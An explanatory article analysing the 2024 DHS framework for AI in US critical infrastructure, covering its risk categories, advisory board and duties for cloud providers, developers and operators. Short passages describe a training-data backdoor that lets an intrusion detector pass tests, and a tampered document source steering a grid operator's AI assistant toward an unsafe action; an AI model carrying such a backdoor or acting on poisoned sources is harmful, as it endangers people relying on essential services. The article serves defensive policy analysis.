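# The 2024 US Homeland Security Framework for AI in Critical Infrastructure

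## What is the framework, and which risks does it address?

The *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* is a guidance document on the safe use of AI in essential services such as electricity, water, banking and health care. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee, published it on 14 November 2024. *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a summary from the same day by the law firm Akin, lists the five groups the framework covers: cloud and compute infrastructure providers, AI developers, owners and operators of critical infrastructure, civil society, and the public sector. All of the framework's recommendations are voluntary.

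Essential services had already begun to use AI by then. Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* lists DHS's examples, which are detecting earthquakes, stabilising power grids and sorting mail. The department worried that the same technology could expose critical systems to "failures or manipulation by nefarious actors", according to a passage from the framework quoted in Healthcare IT News' *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere*.

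### Critical infrastructure and the agencies that look after it

The usual definition of critical infrastructure comes from a law Congress passed in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The official list, CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, has 16 entries: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; health care and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation systems; and water and wastewater.

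That is a large share of the economy, and officials have struggled to decide which parts of it are truly critical. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a DHS database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks.

Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so the federal government works largely through partnerships with them. DHS leads that work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within the department in 2018. Each sector also has at least one lead federal agency, its "sector risk management agency", which deals with the companies day to day. The Congressional Research Service notes that in March 2025, after the framework appeared, DHS ended some of the mechanisms behind these partnerships and told federal bodies to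 hand most of the risk-management work to the states.

### How the framework came about

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave DHS the central role in its plans for critical infrastructure. The lead agencies had 90 days to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. DHS had 180 days to incorporate an existing federal standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, into safety and security guidelines for owners and operators. The order also required the Secretary to set up the advisory board.

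The order also told the president's national security adviser and budget director to coordinate steps, in consultation with DHS, to make the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory within 240 days of their completion. That period ended in late December 2024. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (date and number from the notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

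The impetus for a document that divides up responsibilities came from the board; section 4.3 did not call for one. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a notice from the Homeland Security Digital Library, the board's members found that companies and public bodies needed clear guidance because AI enters infrastructure at several layers of a supply chain. Existing guidance did not deal with those layers one by one.

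The AI Risk Management Framework, for instance, is for everybody. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, published it in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as a higher-level educational tool. It groups the work of handling AI risk under four functions, which Reed, in *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, explains as DHS later applied them:

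- Govern: set the policies and procedures for AI risk over a system's whole life.
- Map: make an inventory of current and proposed uses of AI, with the risks particular to each setting.
- Measure: test systems repeatedly for errors and vulnerabilities.
- Manage: put resources into controlling the risks that the mapping and measuring turned up.

In April 2024, DHS adapted these functions to infrastructure in the guidelines Biden had ordered for owners and operators. CISA led the drafting and started from the January 2024 sector assessments. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that the lead agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. Most involved predictive AI, and the sectors had mainly applied it to functions that were already partly automated. The agencies expected more complex operations to follow.

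The November framework gives AI developers and cloud companies duties of their own alongside those of infrastructure owners and operators, and adds tasks for civil society and government. It was meant for cases where operators depend on things outside their control. A water utility, for example, could follow the April guidelines and still rely on a model whose developer discloses little about the training data, running on a cloud company's machines. Morrison Foerster considers the framework's main advance on earlier federal guidance to be that DHS named the organisations involved and recommended specific measures to each. The firm also calls it the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure, which is true only if the April guidelines are excluded because they address owners and operators alone. Narrower guidance of that kind has continued. US agencies including the FBI, with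 partners in several allied countries, contributed to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), which covers AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment.

### Three categories of risk

The framework sorts risks by cause into three categories, which CISA drew up in December 2023 to help the lead agencies with their first assessments. The definitions appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

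**Attacks using AI.** An attacker may use AI to help plan, automate, improve or scale up a physical attack or a cyberattack, even against a company that uses no AI itself. GAO's example is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into revealing sensitive information or doing something that weakens security. A criminal might use a language model to write hundreds of convincing emails to a power company's engineers, each in the style of a supplier the engineer knows.

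**Attacks targeting AI systems.** Among attacks on the infrastructure's own AI, Reed lists manipulation of algorithms, evasion (inputs designed to make a system misjudge them) and interruption of service. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a subtler method, the backdoor, in which an attacker slips doctored examples into the training data of, say, an intrusion detector. The detector can then pass its usual tests, because the test data does not contain the attacker's trigger, and misbehave only when the trigger appears in operation.

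**Failures in AI design and implementation** arise from how a system was planned, built, installed or maintained, and can happen without an attacker. Reed lists autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability as common forms. An example of brittleness is a utility's demand forecast that was trained on a run of mild winters and goes badly wrong in the first severe one. If the system is also inscrutable, the staff cannot tell from its output that there is a problem.

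This last category may since have become a lower priority in Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, describes an apparent shift from AI safety under Biden's order towards AI security. It uses "AI security" to mean protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks, which does not cover failures like a brittle forecast.

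### Four levels of harm

DHS and the board also ranked harms by how far they reach. The table lists the levels from lowest to highest, based on the law firm Baker McKenzie's account.

| Level | Reach | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The operations, assets, systems or direct supplier of a piece of infrastructure | Flaws in design or deployment that impair service to a local population |
| Sector | A set of assets, with effects on the sector's operations | Failures of AI systems at energy or water utilities; interruptions to medical or financial services; attacks on election infrastructure through misuse of AI |
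| Systemic and cross-sector | Several sectors, through their dependence on one another | AI-enabled cyberattacks that disrupt the information technology sector; environmental damage from growing use of AI; AI incidents that cause large financial losses; sensor errors that cut off access to services; breakdowns in logistics |
| Nationally significant | The country as a whole | Widespread harm to safety or rights; substantial help with conventional, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |

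According to Baker McKenzie, DHS and the board ranked the risks by the scale and severity of the potential harm to set priorities for risk management. The levels apply to all three causes, since an attack and a mistake can do the same harm. If a faulty update to an AI control system shuts down the pumps in one town, the harm is to an asset. If utilities across the country installed the same update, the harm is to the water sector. Once hospitals and power stations run short of water, the harm has spread to other sectors.

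Some of the rankings are debatable. For example, it is unclear why environmental harm from AI adoption should rank above an attack on election infrastructure. A bigger problem is that scale and severity do not show how likely a risk is. GAO defines the level of risk as a combination of an event's potential harm and its likelihood, and its auditors looked for both in the 17 assessments that the lead agencies sent to DHS in January 2024 (one for each sector, and one for a subsector). None measured the two together, and only one identified likelihood at all. The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, among other things, while GAO attributed much of the problem to DHS's instructions. DHS agreed to improve them, but as of February 2026 GAO listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected at the end of March 2027.

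The framework ranks risks by how severe they could be but gives little evidence of how often to expect them. That ranking is a reasonable starting point for the federal government, which has to think about weapons and nationwide failures. The manager of a single water plant would probably do better to start at the bottom of the table, with local faults, because a plant is most likely to face those and best able to prevent them.

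### Do the categories miss how failures spread?

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, raise a more basic objection in their August 2026 survey of research on advanced AI and critical infrastructure. They cite the DHS framework as an example of dividing threats into attacks using AI and attacks on AI. They accept that both matter, but argue that this division, like most traditional ways of classifying threats, does not clearly account for how failures spread from one organisation or sector to another. They would rather ask where new attack and defence capabilities come from, how attackers get in, how failures spread, who really has control when things go wrong, and whether organisations can respond.

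Their main example is an electricity grid. A transmission operator uses an AI assistant, bought from a vendor, that helps with incidents and maintenance by looking things up in manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and during a stressful shift the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired engineer accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, and other software keeps reusing the false information, which slows the recovery. Thapa and colleagues consider existing labels such as data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and operator deception useful for describing parts of this scenario, but they argue that these labels don't explain why a bad document in one database became a problem for the grid.

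This criticism seems right about the two-way split but less fair to the framework, because DHS used more than two categories. The tampering is an attack on an AI system, but a control room where one hurried person can put an unsafe recommendation into effect with no further check is a failure of implementation, which is one of the framework's categories. DHS also considered the links between systems. It made cross-sector harm the second-highest of its four levels, and in the passage that Healthcare IT News quotes, it warned that disruption could be devastating given the "increasingly interconnected nature of these systems".

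The four levels rank harm by where it ends up, but give little help in tracing how it spreads. They show a utility that cross-sector failures are serious, but not which of its own connections to worry about. Thapa and colleagues suggest some possible routes. Many operators may rely on the same underlying model, so one upstream compromise could reach them all. Automated decisions may also carry an error through linked systems faster than people can step in, whereas physical failures used to take hours to spread, which gave operators time to respond. The disagreement over whether to focus on assets or systems predates AI. The Congressional Research Service describes a long-running shift in infrastructure policy from protecting individual assets to keeping whole systems working, but notes that the statutory definition still emphasizes assets and the consequences of losing them. The framework's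 scale partly reflects that emphasis, since it starts with the asset and ranks harm by consequence.

Most of the evidence needed to judge how much weight this point deserves is missing. Thapa and colleagues kept 226 sources after screening, of which 157 cover new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 cover the spread of failures between systems. They attribute the sparse evidence on spread to the difficulty of observing such cascades. They also caution that the counts reflect what researchers have published and are a weak guide to how often these events happen. The mechanism is plausible and the stakes are high, but nobody yet knows how common it is or whether a better classification would have helped anyone stop it.

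The framework was designed to address one part of the grid example. Thapa and colleagues list uncertainty over whether the vendor or the operator is responsible as one cause of delayed recovery. DHS tried to settle this in advance by giving each of them duties, which a list of risks alone could not do.

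## Who sat on the advisory board, and what became of it?

Alejandro Mayorkas, Secretary of Homeland Security under President Biden, announced the 22 members of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024 and chaired the board. The Trump administration dismissed the members after less than nine months, and DHS abolished the board in March 2025.

### An advisory body outside the usual rules

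DHS's founding notice for the board, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), described its duties as "solely advisory" and limited them to giving the Secretary information, advice and recommendations. The board could have up to 35 members besides the Secretary, who chaired it without a vote. Members served two-year terms, and the Secretary could dismiss them at any time or reappoint them up to twice.

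All the board's members sat as representatives, which in federal practice means they spoke for an organisation or interest. DHS ruled out making them special government employees, a status that brings many outside advisers under federal conflict-of-interest laws. The head of an AI company could therefore advise on guidance for AI companies without having to sell shares or step aside.

Mayorkas also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that makes most outside advice to federal agencies public. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* sets out the usual requirements. A committee needs a charter that defines its mission and duties, and the agency files copies with Congress and the Library of Congress. Its members must represent a balance of viewpoints. It must announce its meetings and open them to the public, and the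 agency must normally let people inspect detailed minutes.

DHS justified the exemption by citing the "sensitive nature of the subject matter", a fair concern, since few executives would discuss weaknesses in their systems in front of reporters. But the Act already allows agencies to close meetings on certain grounds, so a complete exemption arguably went further than necessary. DHS promised a balanced membership in the notice but left its own staff to judge the balance. The department also had no duty to publish minutes, so it could decide how much outsiders learned about the meetings. Press accounts of the first meeting rely on what Mayorkas told an audience and reporters afterwards.

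### The members

Mayorkas said he was personally involved in choosing the members, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. The table groups the 22 names in DHS's announcement, which SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reprints in full.

| Group | Inaugural members |
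|---|---|
| Heads of technology companies (10) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
| Heads of other large companies (3) | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
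| Public officials (3) | Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) |
| Civil society and academia (6) | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |

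The categories of members are a little loose. Quartz, for instance, placed Chowdhury among the technology executives, although her organization, Humane Intelligence, is a nonprofit that reviews companies' AI models for safety and ethics. Company heads held well over half the seats whether or not she is included.

The membership may have changed by November. At the framework's launch, Mayorkas told reporters that all 23 members supported its practices, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. He may have been counting himself, since the founding notice made the Secretary a non-voting member, or someone may have joined. *DHS Issues AI Framework to Secure Critical Infrastructure* (Kirkland, 2024) quotes praise for the framework from Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, who was not on the April list, but does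 not call him a member. *Matt Garman rose from intern to AWS CEO* (Del Rey, 2024) reported that by December 2024 Garman had replaced Selipsky as head of Amazon Web Services, but it is unclear whether Selipsky stayed on the board, left it or gave his seat to Garman.

### From the first meeting to the framework

The board first met on 6 May 2024 and planned to meet every quarter. DHS had initially asked it to recommend how essential services could adopt AI safely, and to provide a forum where the department, infrastructure companies and AI leaders could share information about security risks.

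Mayorkas described the first discussion a day later at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco. Members had talked about infrastructure security, but several had also warned that DHS's own use of AI might perpetuate bias, according to The Record's *Mayorkas*. GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reports that he concluded civil rights were "part and parcel of safety". Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* lists practical problems that members also identified: a lack of common approaches to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and a reluctance to share information within industries.

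Some of this appears in the November framework, which asks cloud companies to secure their data centres physically and encourages operators to share results on how AI systems perform. The framework also puts widespread harm to rights at its highest level of severity. The board's civil rights members may have contributed to that, although Biden's order had already put heavy emphasis on civil rights.

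It is harder to establish how much of the text the members wrote. Boak (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, described guidelines developed "in consultation with" the board. DHS used a stronger phrase, "developed by and for" organisations at each layer of the AI supply chain. On a quarterly schedule, the board would have met two or three times before publication, so DHS officials and the members' staff probably did most of the drafting between meetings. Mayorkas said that industry had been "intensely engaged" and had helped make the guidelines practical. He also called it "exceedingly rare" for leading AI developers to work directly with civil society on such questions, according to FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board*.

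Mayorkas's report of unanimous support deserves some weight, because members such as Altman and Wiley had very different concerns. But he was the chairman describing a private process, and the members were endorsing voluntary guidance, which commits nobody to much. Amodei's public statement was approving but measured. He welcomed the provisions on evaluating models, testing their security and building secure internal systems, and called these "key areas for continued analysis and discussion". Mayorkas told reporters he expected the members to implement the guidelines and persuade others to follow them.

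### Criticism of the membership

Objections began as soon as DHS published the names. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru wrote on X, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*). In *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*, McKay warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the public bodies meant to oversee it. Many of the companies on the board stood to gain or lose money from its advice.

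Most of the AI developers on the board sold access to closed models, which customers can use but cannot download or inspect. Their main rivals included open-source models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer and security researcher at the software security company AppOmni, argued that developers of closed models had an incentive to recommend against open models "for 'safety reasons'" when doing so would help their business. He was otherwise fairly hopeful about the board, which he thought could explain how AI systems work and help developers and infrastructure companies share knowledge.

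The board lacked several prominent backers of open models. Goldman names Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Hugging Face and Databricks. "We were snubbed," wrote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Mayorkas said he had left out social media companies because he considered their work a separate business, outside the board's main focus. That doesn't really answer the critics, who wanted Meta on the board because of Llama, its family of partly open models. Alphabet also had a seat, even though it owns YouTube.

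The omission mattered for the framework because guidance that splits duties between developers and operators has to deal with open models. If a water utility downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may not know the utility is using it, and may be unable to monitor it or switch it off. One of DHS's own 2024 pilot projects used an open-source model to summarise law enforcement reports, and according to Federal News Network, the department valued the flexibility this gave it. The board's members had some familiarity with open models, since Google had released its open Gemma models in February 2024, but no member came from an organisation that depended mainly on them.

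The conflict of interest does not seem to have led to the advice against open models that Thacker feared, since the summaries of the framework by Kirkland and Biometric Update include none. Subtler influence is hard to rule out because, without public minutes, outsiders cannot tell which proposals the companies resisted or what was dropped from earlier drafts.

In reply, Mayorkas told reporters that it was "very important to bring key developers" onto the board, given their experience and their power to shape what AI becomes. He said he had "no hesitation" about appointing Altman. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the number of technology executives, he said they understood that the board's mission was not "about business development".

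He was right that they needed to be present. Without their help, officials could easily have drafted duties for developers and cloud companies that were impossible or useless. But this is a weaker argument for giving them ten of the 22 seats. These companies also had an interest in the form of the guidance. Government Technology reported that Mayorkas said in November that wide adoption of the voluntary framework might help delay or prevent premature regulation, which many AI companies would welcome. However, the framework also suggests that governments use law and regulation to advance AI standards, and a board controlled by the industry would probably not have approved that.

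### Which sectors had no operator?

Press criticism focused on which AI companies had seats. The shortage of infrastructure operators on the board seems at least as serious, given that the document is about infrastructure. Mayorkas said he had sought members who together would represent "each integral part of the ecosystem". The board did include all five groups that the framework addresses, but it did not come close to covering the 16 official infrastructure sectors.

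The information technology sector was well represented by technology companies. Delta operates in transportation, Northrop Grumman in the defence industrial base and Occidental in energy and chemicals. Harrell and Moore could speak for government services and, to some extent, emergency services. But the board had no one from a bank, a hospital or health system, a food producer, a nuclear plant operator, or commercial facilities such as stadiums and shopping centres. It had no one from a telephone company either, although Alphabet runs a broadband business.

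It is less clear whether the board represented the water and electricity sectors. No utility executive was a member, but Seattle Mayor Bruce Harrell was, and his city owns its water and power utilities. The power utility also runs hydroelectric dams. Harrell therefore had a direct interest in water, electricity and dams, although DHS introduced him as a mayor and as chair of a technology committee for the US Conference of Mayors.

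DHS had other ways to learn about the sectors missing from the board, including the lead agencies' risk assessments. But those agencies don't operate the infrastructure themselves. A hospital's technology chief, for example, could have told the board which duties a hospital has the staff to carry out. The board had room for people like this, since its founding notice allowed 13 more members.

### Dismissal in January, termination in March

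The board's future was in doubt from the day the framework came out, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Trump had said he would repeal Executive Order 14110. Mayorkas told reporters that he could not speak for the next administration but hoped the board would continue, and he predicted that the framework would last in any case.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This removed the presidential instruction to have a board but did not abolish the board itself. DHS had set it up under both the order and a section of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 that lets the Secretary create advisory committees. The Act was still in force, so a new Secretary could have kept the board.

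On the same day, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman immediately ended all current memberships on DHS advisory committees. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) quotes his memo, which cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to prioritizing national security in the department's activities. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* confirms that the AI board's members were among those dismissed. The dismissals drew most attention for their effect on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating a Chinese hack of American telecommunications companies.

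A former DHS adviser, writing in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), called the dismissals dangerous and purely political, and predicted that the new committees would tell the department what Trump wanted to hear. No new committee replaced the AI board. Huffman's memo covered every DHS committee, so it is poor evidence of what the new administration thought of the AI board's work.

The board existed without its appointed members for the next few weeks. DHS then terminated it and seven other bodies, effective 7 March 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* records this as separate from Huffman's earlier memo, and the official reason was different. In February Trump had signed Executive Order 14217, on reducing the federal bureaucracy, which directed senior aides to identify unnecessary advisory committees. DHS's *Notice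 of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cited that order and the Secretary's finding that closing the eight bodies was in the department's "best interest". It gave no reason specific to AI. It also cited the Federal Advisory Committee Act, from which Mayorkas had exempted the board, and the section of the Homeland Security Act he had used to create it.

The list also included the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a long-standing forum in which companies and federal agencies discussed how to protect infrastructure. DHS did not withdraw the framework in the notice. Mayorkas had called the framework "a living document" that would change with the industry, but the department had now closed the board that helped develop it.

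## What does the framework ask of each group?

DHS arranged the duties in a grid of five groups and five "responsibility areas". The first is securing environments, meaning the computers, networks and buildings where AI is developed and run. The others are responsible design of models and systems, data governance, safe and secure deployment, and monitoring of performance and impact.

The table covers the three groups that host, build or use AI, and draws mostly on Baker McKenzie's summary. A few of the duties could fit under more than one heading.

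| Responsibility area | Cloud and compute infrastructure providers | AI developers | Owners and operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environments | Vet hardware and software suppliers; manage access; protect sites physically | Manage access to models and data; prepare incident response plans | Secure existing IT systems |
| Responsible design | Report vulnerabilities | Build in security from the start; test for dangerous capabilities, bias and failure; check that models reflect human values | Set rules for buying AI; assess each use and its risks; add safety mechanisms and human oversight |
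| Data governance | Keep data confidential and available | Respect privacy and individual choice; promote the quality of data and outputs | Protect customer data used to adapt models; manage data collection |
| Safe and secure deployment | Test systems | Match access to risk; label AI-generated content; validate uses; inform customers and the public; handle reports of vulnerabilities | Keep up basic cybersecurity; tell the public about AI use; train staff |
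| Monitoring | Watch for anomalies; prepare for incidents; set up reporting routes | Watch for unusual or hostile activity; communicate and address risks; support independent assessments | Include AI in incident plans; share performance data; test periodically and after incidents; keep backup systems |

Baker McKenzie lists ten duties for cloud providers, 15 for developers and 16 for owners and operators. The group with the most duties includes small-town waterworks, which are often badly placed to carry them out. Sheh and Geappen (2025) argue in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* that end users of AI tend to bear the most risk and liability but have the least information and power to control it.

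### Cloud and compute infrastructure providers

Most of the cloud companies' duties are ordinary security work, but a lapse could affect many customers at once. Vetting suppliers means checking that a data centre's hardware and software are reliable and secure. Access management means deciding which people and programs can reach a customer's systems, and physical security means keeping intruders away from the machines. Morrison Foerster also lists encryption, which protects confidential customer data used to train a model or fine-tune one (adapt an existing model with extra data).

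DHS also asked these companies to work closely with their customers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, they should scan their infrastructure for threats, including threats from AI, or enable customers to do so. They should also agree on backup plans with customers who run critical services. For example, a hospital whose software runs in a single data centre needs to know what will take over if the centre loses power.

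Cloud companies and customers should also agree on how to report suspicious or harmful activity. Where appropriate, they should use existing channels such as information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in a sector warn each other about threats. *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (Zupan, 2024) introduced the framework to members of WaterISAC, the centre for water utilities, five days after its publication. The notice listed the five responsibility areas and encouraged members who were using or considering AI to read the details.

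### AI developers

The framework uses the term "AI developer" broadly. Baker McKenzie quotes a definition that covers organisations that develop or train models or applications, and those that "enable access" to them, including through other companies' platforms. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model could therefore have two sets of duties, as could a utility that trains its own model.

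Developers should follow Secure by Design, an approach CISA promotes in which manufacturers build security into their products from the start. They should also look for dangerous capabilities. Alston & Bird describes this as having and following a strategy for identifying capabilities related to autonomous activity, the physical and life sciences, cybersecurity and anything else that could affect infrastructure in high-risk settings. For instance, a developer might test whether a new model can break into a simulated utility network. It could then restrict the model to customers it has vetted, which is one way to match access to risk.

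For most operators, the duties that deal with everyday failures probably matter more. The framework asks developers to test for bias, vulnerabilities and the ways a model can fail, and to check that it works as planned under normal conditions and a wide range of others. It also asks them to give infrastructure customers what they need to make their own risk assessments. This last duty is important because a utility cannot assess a product properly if the seller won't explain how it was tested.

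Qualifiers soften several developer duties. Morrison Foerster reports that developers should identify AI-generated or manipulated content only "where technically feasible and commercially reasonable". If someone used a company's voice generator to fake a utility's announcement that the tap water was safe, the company could say that a reliable label was impossible or too expensive. Developers should also support independent assessments for models that present "heightened risks" to infrastructure and consumers. The law firms' summaries don't mention a threshold for heightened risk or anyone to set one, so in practice the developer probably decides.

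Some flexibility is sensible in a document that covers everything from dams to banks. For example, labeling the output of a model that sends numbers to a pump controller would be pointless. But a qualifier of this kind works best when outsiders can question how a company applies it. DHS could have asked developers to publish their reasons whenever they decided a label was unreasonable or an outside assessment unnecessary.

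The framework also asks developers to make models reflect human values and goals. According to Alston & Bird, the aim is models that are helpful, accurate, unbiased and transparent. A utility can check accuracy against its own records, but it would struggle to tell whether a developer had done enough on the other three.

### Owners and operators

Before buying an AI system, an operator should have procurement rules, assess the intended use and decide what safety mechanisms that use needs. For a pump, the mechanism might be a fixed pressure limit that the AI cannot override. Alston & Bird also mentions involving executives in key decisions, which would stop a department from quietly connecting a new AI tool to equipment the whole organisation depends on.

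The human oversight duty is loosely worded. In Alston & Bird's version, the duty is to have "appropriate human involvement" in "making or informing" consequential decisions that could harm infrastructure. Read literally, this would allow a person to supply information while software makes the decision. The December 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA and other agencies is stricter. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of physical equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

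A person in the control room helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They suggest teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they see and hear. This adds some detail to the framework's brief recommendation to train the workforce.

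Once a system is running, operators should test it periodically and after incidents, include AI in their incident response plans, and keep backups in case it fails. They should also track its performance and share the results to inform developers about potential impacts, according to Government Technology. Developers would otherwise learn little about how a model behaves in a real plant. But sharing takes the operator's staff time and may mean admitting mistakes, while much of the benefit goes to the developer and its other customers. Board members had already said that reluctance to share information was a problem, and the reported duties do little to change the incentives.

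### Civil society and the public sector

Baker McKenzie lists six tasks for civil society, which includes universities, unions and nonprofits. These organizations should help write standards, support research, educate policymakers and the public, and promote technologies that protect privacy. They should also help define the values that guide AI development, and consider infrastructure when they work on standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

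The last of these may be the most useful. A university could work with several utilities to write a set of difficult test cases for water treatment, which any developer could run. According to Biometric Update, DHS encouraged research on evaluating AI specifically for infrastructure. But no one is in charge of "civil society" as a group, so if nobody writes the water tests, no particular university or charity has failed to do its part.

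Government agencies have duties as users of AI and as protectors of the public when others use it. As users, they should adopt AI responsibly to improve services, and they should avoid uses that discriminate, invade privacy or violate other legal rights. The reported wording is firmer for agencies than for companies. According to Alston & Bird's summary, agencies should ensure that AI "never conflicts with core governmental functions", and Federal News Network quotes a statement that public bodies "should not fund discriminatory technologies".

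The framework asks governments to protect the public by responding to emergencies, supporting research, working with other countries and checking that companies are protecting people's rights. It also leaves governments to write clearer rules for reporting incidents. In a passage quoted by Federal News Network, DHS says that laws and regulations should protect fundamental rights, make compliance simpler, harmonise legal requirements and "clarify incident reporting processes".

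The public sector also overlaps with the other groups. Morrison Foerster's definition of the public sector includes entities that government controls, which would cover a city-owned water utility. Because that utility is also an owner and operator, it has the 16 duties of an operator as well as those of a public body, often with a small staff to carry them out.

### Where the duties overlap

The framework asks all three groups in the table to prepare for incidents, test systems and monitor them. Some of this overlap is useful because each group sees different things. A cloud company can see that a server is failing, a developer can compare a model's behaviour across many customers, and the operator of a water plant knows whether the water is clean.

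Mayorkas called safety and security "a shared responsibility". That is reasonable for monitoring, but each company may assume another is checking. Three incident plans are also of limited use if they give different instructions about who calls whom. According to Alston & Bird, the framework asks cloud companies to work with customers on backup plans and reporting routes, but the published summaries mention no similar duty for all three groups to agree on a single plan.

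Some duties can also conflict. A cloud company that keeps customer data confidential may be unable to see a model's responses to those customers. An operator that guards its data closely gives the developer less information to learn from. Companies can usually resolve these conflicts, but they need to make arrangements to do so, such as sharing error rates without the underlying records.

### An invented example: a bad update at a water utility

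Suppose a water utility uses a model to recommend how much chlorine to add to drinking water. A software company built the model and runs it on a cloud provider's machines. The utility's staff can accept or reject each recommendation. After a year of good advice, they accept nearly every one.

In January, the developer installs an update. The new version performs better on average, but its training data came mostly from warm places, and it recommends too little chlorine when the water is cold. The night shift accepts the recommendation. Chlorine disinfects more slowly in cold water, so the dose may no longer kill enough bacteria.

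The utility, the companies and the fault are invented, but the technology is in use. *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, a Wastewater Digest article by two engineers at the contractor Jacobs, describes models that recommend chemical doses at several American plants. Operators at one plant in Pima County, Arizona, follow the advice "nearly 100% of the time" and have cut the feed rate of disinfection chemicals by 49%. The article reports that the plant has stayed within its permit throughout. Most of the plants it describes treat wastewater. The models learn from each plant's own records, which should make the invented fault less likely there.

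Even so, these savings come partly from removing a safety margin. Operators at a plant in Wilmington, Delaware, had long used high doses as a precaution because laboratory results for bacteria took one to three days. A model that recommends lower doses can save a lot of money, but it leaves less room for error if it is wrong.

The developer had the best chance to prevent the fault. It should have tested the update under a wide range of conditions, including cold water, which is an obvious one for a product sold to water utilities. The utility could also have set a minimum dose outside the model, as part of its duty to add safety mechanisms, and required a supervisor's approval for staff to go below it.

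It is less clear that the utility should have tested the update. Baker McKenzie reports that operators should test systems periodically and after incidents. An update in January could easily fall between two scheduled tests, and it would not prompt another test until something went wrong. The developer should give customers "meaningful transparency", which might include notice of a new version. But no duty in the published summaries specifically requires developers to announce updates, or to let customers keep the old version until they have tested the new one.

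Updates can be easy to miss. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a medical records tablet whose new version includes an AI-enhanced keyboard. Someone used to the old keyboard may not realise at first that AI is now altering what goes into a patient's file.

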